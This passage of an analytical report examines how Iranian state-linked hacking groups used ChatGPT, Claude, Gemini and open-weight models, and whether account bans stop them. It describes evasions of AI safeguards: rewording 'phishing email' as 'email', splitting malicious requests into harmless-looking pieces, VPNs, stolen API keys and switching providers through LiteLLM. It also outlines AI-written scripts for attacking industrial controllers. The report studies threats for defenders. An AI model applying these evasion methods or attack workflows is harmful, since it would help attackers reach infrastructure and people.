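The two companies could also see only their own models, and Bajak reported that every case they detected involved those models. If Crimson Sandstorm was also using a competitor's chatbot, they could not see that part of its work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the attackers OpenAI disrupts increasingly appear to use several models, and the 2026 report of the same title adds that they may switch between models at different stages of an operation. The Braunschweig researchers used open-weight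 models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, because an attacker who wanted secrecy would do the same. There is no evidence that Crimson Sandstorm used competitors' models or open-weight models in 2023.

Microsoft has a good reply, because it sees much more than a chatbot company does. It runs email services, makes the antivirus software built into Windows and investigates break-ins, and its inquiry began with the attackers' infrastructure. It had some chance of connecting a chat with a victim, so its statement carries more weight than the same statement from OpenAI alone would. But Microsoft did not say that it had compared the emails from the chats with emails its customers received, and it would have missed many attacks on people who use other companies' products.

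### The companies' interests and the outside critics

Both companies had commercial reasons to prefer a reassuring conclusion, since they were selling the models in question and Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Microsoft also sells security products, and its post promoted one of them, the AI tool Copilot for Security. It can therefore profit from alarm too, as its use of the 54% figure suggests.

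However, OpenAI and Microsoft chose to disclose the misuse when they could have closed the accounts quietly and avoided headlines about Iranian and North Korean hackers using ChatGPT. Microsoft said it wanted to expose "early-stage, incremental moves" and help other defenders. The disclosure is decent evidence that the companies were not trying to hide the misuse. It is weaker evidence that they measured the benefit to the attackers correctly, because a company can disclose an incident and still describe it in the most favorable terms.

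None of the outside experts Bajak quoted on the announcement said that the five groups had already gained much. Amit Yoran, then chief executive of the security firm Tenable, said that "of course" bad actors were using large language models, and traced this to the original decision to release them. His claim was about whether they were using the models in 2024, not how much they gained. Edward Amoroso, a New York University professor and former chief security officer of AT&T, acknowledged that the threat might not be immediately obvious, but predicted that AI would eventually become "one of the most powerful weapons in every nation-state military's offense". That prediction could come true even if the companies were right about Crimson Sandstorm.

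Gary McGraw, co-founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, criticised the business model, asking why the companies did not build more secure models "instead of selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create". His complaint, mainly about weaknesses in the models themselves, is fair, but a more secure model might still have written Crimson Sandstorm's emails. Heiding and colleagues found that most models refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when the request said just "email". They warned that stricter refusals would also block legitimate users, since a good phishing email differs from an honest one only in the sender's intent.

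## What Iranian groups have done with AI since 2024

The two views of Crimson Sandstorm's accounts differ on whether AI models give hackers new abilities or only save them time, whether an AI company's records can show which, and whether closing accounts stops a determined group. OpenAI and Microsoft published too little in February 2024 to settle these questions. Companies and governments have since described many other Iranian users of AI, and most of the useful evidence comes from those cases.

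None of these reports documents any later use of AI by Crimson Sandstorm itself. The closest case is RedKitten, a January 2026 campaign discovered by the security firm HarfangLab. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) summarises it. The hackers targeted Iranian activists and non-governmental organisations with Excel files presented as lists of protesters killed in a government crackdown. Opening a file installed malware. HarfangLab found several signs that a language model had helped write the code, and thought the methods resembled Imperial Kitten's. But it treated RedKitten as a new actor, and other Iranian groups also target dissidents with malicious documents.

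Recorded Future also cites signs of AI-assisted programming in malware from Nimbus Manticore (another name for UNC1549, or Smoke Sandstorm). Some vendors treat this group and Crimson Sandstorm as one. Recorded Future doesn't argue that they are, so this isn't evidence about Crimson Sandstorm either.

### Ability or speed

CyberAv3ngers, another group with reported links to the Revolutionary Guard, is the best test case because researchers have described its use of AI twice, two years apart. It attacks programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and refrigerators. In late 2023 it compromised controllers at a water authority in Pennsylvania and cut off water in part of Ireland for two days.

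In October 2024, OpenAI closed accounts that appeared to belong to CyberAv3ngers. According to OpenAI's *CyberAv3ngers* (2024), the users asked for the default passwords of particular industrial devices, lists of electricity companies and common controllers in Jordan, and ways to disguise malicious code. They also sought help with scripts, including a program that communicates over Modbus, a common industrial protocol. OpenAI concluded that the chats had given them no "novel capability, resource, or information". It had reached a similar conclusion about Crimson Sandstorm eight months earlier. This is plausible for the passwords, at least, since a search engine would have found them.

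That month OpenAI reached the same conclusion about STORM-0817, an Iran-based group that used ChatGPT to debug Android spyware and a tool for copying Instagram profiles. But OpenAI's *STORM-0817* (2024) describes the spyware as fairly rudimentary and still in development, so help with basic code may have been more useful to this group than to Crimson Sandstorm.

By August 2026, the official language was much stronger. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), from the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, warned that hackers were using AI-generated code to prepare attacks on controllers in the United States. The hackers find exposed Siemens controllers with internet scanning services. They then have an AI model write scripts that use snap7, a free library for communicating with those controllers, and quickly revise the scripts. The resulting script can read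 and change a controller's memory while disguised as an ordinary monitoring tool.

The advisory describes this as "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required", but the agencies published no measurements and didn't attribute the activity to any group or country. The security firm Anomali attributes it to CyberAv3ngers in *Iran / Israel Conflict* (2026). That may be right, but the advisory doesn't support it. Several of the same agencies had named Iranian-affiliated hackers in a separate advisory on controllers in April, which CISA and its partners updated in July. They are evidently willing to name Iran, so the lack of attribution in the August advisory is a reason for caution about Anomali's claim.

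The flaws, weak passwords, library and scanning services in the August recipe were all already public. By the standard OpenAI used in 2024, AI's contribution would still count as incremental. But a person who could not write a working script can now get one, which is a new ability for that person even if it isn't for the group.

A large enough time saving also starts to look like a new ability. In *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026), Sean Tufts of the security company Claroty said the company had used AI to recreate six months of manual research on Danfoss refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6. Claroty sells protection for such equipment and had presumably learned from the original research what to look for, so an attacker without that knowledge might take much longer. Even so, a group that would never spend six months studying supermarket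 refrigerators might well study them if it took only an afternoon.

On 11 and 12 October 2026, hackers changed the defrost settings on refrigerators at more than 700 supermarkets in France, causing fires and spoiling food worth tens of millions of euros, according to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026). France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the Revolutionary Guard's cyber command. Recorded Future thinks CyberAv3ngers, which it calls GreenJuliett, is probably part of that unit. In November, Recorded Future reported finding AI tools on servers that the group's operators likely used.

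Recorded Future has not concluded that AI made the French attack possible. Sabin reports that its researchers believe the group or an affiliate was probably behind two waves of attacks on European industrial systems, but they have not independently tied the group's servers to the refrigeration attacks. They also have not established that AI played any part in those attacks, or that the group is preparing another. Tufts thought geopolitics was driving the increase in industrial hacking more than AI was, because Iran was at war with the United States and its hackers had "taken the gloves off".

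There is firmer evidence of AI use in other Iranian operations, and Recorded Future describes two cases. Ababil of Minab, a hacking persona with likely ties to Iran's intelligence ministry, reportedly used ChatGPT to improve a script that listed and deleted databases during an attack on the American vehicle-tracking service Vyncs in April 2026. Google found that APT42, which Microsoft calls Mint Sandstorm, had given Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the target to respond. The APT42 case is close to Crimson Sandstorm's own speciality but goes further than the requests Microsoft listed in 2024, because APT42 used the model to help choose the approach as well as write the message.

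After reviewing such cases in July 2026, Recorded Future concluded that AI had very likely accelerated what Iran could already do and had not created new capabilities. Iranian hackers still relied on phishing, stolen passwords and data-wiping malware. HarfangLab thought the hackers behind RedKitten had built the campaign quickly with AI, but that AI could not make up for hasty work and a "lack of deep technical understanding". On this evidence, the 2024 verdict on ability has held up fairly well for Iranian groups as a whole. It is less convincing for the individuals within them, and it looks most likely to fail in the industrial cases.

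### What the companies' records can show

OpenAI and Microsoft have since given quite different assessments. In October 2025, OpenAI still said that AI was making attackers more efficient without giving them new capabilities. In March 2026, Microsoft reported that it had seen attackers experiment with AI agents, but not yet at scale. Most of the examples it named were North Korean.

Two months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift towards the "industrial-scale application" of AI by attackers. In September, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-funded state operations and individual hackers. Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reported that by November, Google and its security subsidiary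 Mandiant had found an attack framework that exploited already patched flaws without human input.

Better models explain some of this change, but the companies also ask different questions. OpenAI's 2024 verdicts turned on whether a model had supplied anything that public tools could not. Anthropic defines uplift as the boost in capability from AI, or how much more harm an actor caused with AI than it would have caused without it. It considers three things:

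- **Speed** is how quickly the actor works. One criminal group went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.
- **Scale** is how much the actor can take on at once. In another case, hackers who had broken into one software provider extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.
- **Depth** is the hardest to pin down. Anthropic uses the word both for the expertise an actor can draw on and for how far into a target's systems it can reach.

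By this measure, as by the NCSC's, an attacker who only gets faster has received uplift, though OpenAI might call the same help incremental. The two companies agree about technique. Anthropic found that none of the hacking operations in its opening section depended on a method new to defenders, but it thought the cost of the labour had changed.

Anthropic's definition has a weakness, because a boost in capability does not necessarily increase harm. A group can build excellent spyware with a model's help and never use it. Anthropic also did not estimate what the actors in its Iranian cases would have done without AI, or rate those cases for speed, scale and depth. Its strongest claims are in the report's opening section on hacking, which covers Russian, Chinese and criminal groups and a French-speaking activist. The Iranian cases appear later.

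| Anthropic's label | What the actors did with Claude | Effect reported |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-34001 | People at three state propaganda bodies wrote campaign plans, manuals and fake personas | Channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guard spread the content |
| GTG-34007 | Two units with links to paramilitary and domestic security agencies built surveillance tools and analysed 155,216 tweets | A unit member used a malicious Firefox extension to collect social media users' identities in bulk |
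| GTG-30004 | An actor researched people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora and, separately, disguised malware | Profiles of hundreds of people, but no reported break-in |
| GTG-30005 | An actor compiled targeting handbooks on US naval forces and designed parts of a surveillance system for use inside Iran | No reported attack |
| GTG-30006 | An actor built spyware, phishing pages and tools for stealing mailboxes, aimed at people in Iran | Building and testing, with no live operations run through Claude |

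Anthropic did not link any of these cases to a named hacking group. GTG-30005's interest in ships resembles Imperial Kitten's search for a vessel in January 2024, but many Iranian organisations had reason to track the US Navy in 2026.

GTG-30006 is the most useful comparison with Crimson Sandstorm, whose 2024 requests were for snippets of code to evade detection and disable antivirus software. Two years later, GTG-30006 used free Claude accounts to build most of a toolkit, including a Windows implant that recorded keystrokes, took screenshots, extracted passwords from Chrome and examined the computer's Microsoft security software. A companion program, modified to get past antivirus tools, helped to install the implant. Crimson Sandstorm's programmers had written malware with some of these functions themselves.

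Like OpenAI's in 2024, these records reveal little about what happened after the groups used the AI. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see an influence operation once it goes live, and for GTG-30006 it could describe the tools but not what became of them. It also chose its most notable cases, so they are a poor guide to typical misuse. But Anthropic did report what Claude refused, where its safeguards failed and, in several cases, how many accounts it had banned, none of which OpenAI or Microsoft disclosed about Crimson Sandstorm.

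Researchers have also begun to find evidence on attackers' own computers. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) analysed prompt logs that Talos had collected from these computers, which were running AI tools from several companies. Such logs can cover work that any single provider would see only in part.

Malware can also contain signs of AI use. In code from MuddyWater, an Iranian group that Microsoft calls Mango Sandstorm, the security firm Group-IB found emojis in messages meant for the programmer. People rarely write code that way, but language models often do. The emojis suggest that a model wrote some of the code, but they don't show how long the programmer would have taken without it. This kind of evidence also misses programmers who delete the emojis.

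Google can link attackers' use of AI to actual break-ins better than most companies can, because it runs Gemini and its Mandiant staff investigate break-ins. Its May 2026 assessment drew on both sources. Its stronger conclusion is therefore harder to dismiss than one based on chat records alone, but it covers attackers in general, not Iran specifically.

### Whether closing accounts stops a group

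CyberAv3ngers lost its ChatGPT accounts in October 2024. In October 2026, according to IntelFusions, Recorded Future found a configuration for LiteLLM on servers the group's operators likely used, along with chat applications built for Persian speakers. LiteLLM is a free program that gives users access to models from several companies through one interface. If one company closes an account, the operator can send the same requests to another company's model.

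Recorded Future also saw traffic between servers that host Claude and the network the group uses to hide its location. It has not confirmed any particular misuse, and the traffic alone doesn't show what anyone asked. Still, if the attribution is right, the ban did not end the group's interest in AI. The group has also remained active, and Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) analyses its campaign against industrial systems exposed to the internet.

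Users can get around a provider's access controls without much difficulty. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the propagandists in GTG-34001 used virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and verified their accounts with foreign phone numbers. The actor in GTG-30006 spread its work over accounts in 16 organisations, each with a single user. A person running a fake-news operation in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

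Stolen access is a more serious problem. Companies that build on Claude use API keys, long passwords that let their software call the model. Anthropic describes a criminal trade in stolen keys, including resellers who pass customers' requests through them. The French-speaking activist ran a hacking campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Because the user looks like a legitimate customer to the provider, stolen keys undermine Microsoft's 2024 method of starting from servers it already knew. Anthropic's examples of stolen keys do not involve Iranian hackers, but Iranian hackers could use the same trade.

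A group can also choose a model that no American company controls. Recorded Future (2026) lists a case in which APT28 malware broke into a computer and then used Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model. APT28, also called Forest Blizzard, is the Russian group whose accounts OpenAI closed alongside Crimson Sandstorm's. Recorded Future files the case under cloud abuse, so the malware probably called a copy of Qwen on somebody else's servers. If the group ran Qwen on its own machines, it would have no account for anyone to close.

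In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a national surveillance platform that runs on local models. Anthropic's ban on the consultant stopped the design work but had no effect on the finished system. These reports describe no comparable case of an Iranian hacking group running an open-weight model. Recorded Future found chat applications on the group's own servers, but the models behind them may have run elsewhere.

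Removing attack software from public view has similar limits. ARTEX, a free AI agent that carries out break-ins largely by itself, clearly stayed in use after the code-hosting site GitHub removed it. Researchers found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). That number probably overstates the growth because the researchers counted internet addresses. Recorded Future found that only about one in six ARTEX servers stayed up for a whole month, so one operator who keeps changing servers could be counted many times.

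The best argument for pursuing the accounts is how much investigators learn from them. STORM-0817 pasted unfinished spyware into ChatGPT, which let OpenAI identify what data the spyware collected, how its control server worked and which web domain the group was using for tests. The group had apparently tried its Instagram tool on an Iranian journalist critical of the government. OpenAI passed technical details to other companies while the group was still building parts of the operation, when such details are especially useful.

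OpenAI similarly learned from the CyberAv3ngers chats about several products that earlier public reporting had not connected with the group, and about the group's interest in Jordan and Central Europe. Between August and October 2026, Recorded Future saw servers linked to the group scanning or trying to break into firewalls in six Middle Eastern countries, including Jordan. This one match proves little, since Jordan is an obvious target for Iran, but a defender there who read OpenAI's report in 2024 would have had two years' warning.

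OpenAI learned all of this by reading the chats, which it could have done without closing the accounts. Once it closed them, it could no longer see what the group did next. But leaving them open would have meant knowingly helping hackers who had already interfered with water supplies, so it is hard to blame the company for banning them. Companies can recover some of the lost information by sharing what they know. After OpenAI told Anthropic that people it had banned were returning to its platform, Anthropic found and removed a political influence operation in Kenya that was using Claude.

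Closures and refusals also make the work harder. Claude refused nine out of ten of GTG-30006's openly malicious requests, so the actor split the work into small, innocent-looking pieces, which got through more often. Planning and disguising requests takes up some of the time the model was supposed to save, which matters to a group that mainly gains speed from AI. It is unclear how much time is lost, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported how long an Iranian group took to resume work after a ban.
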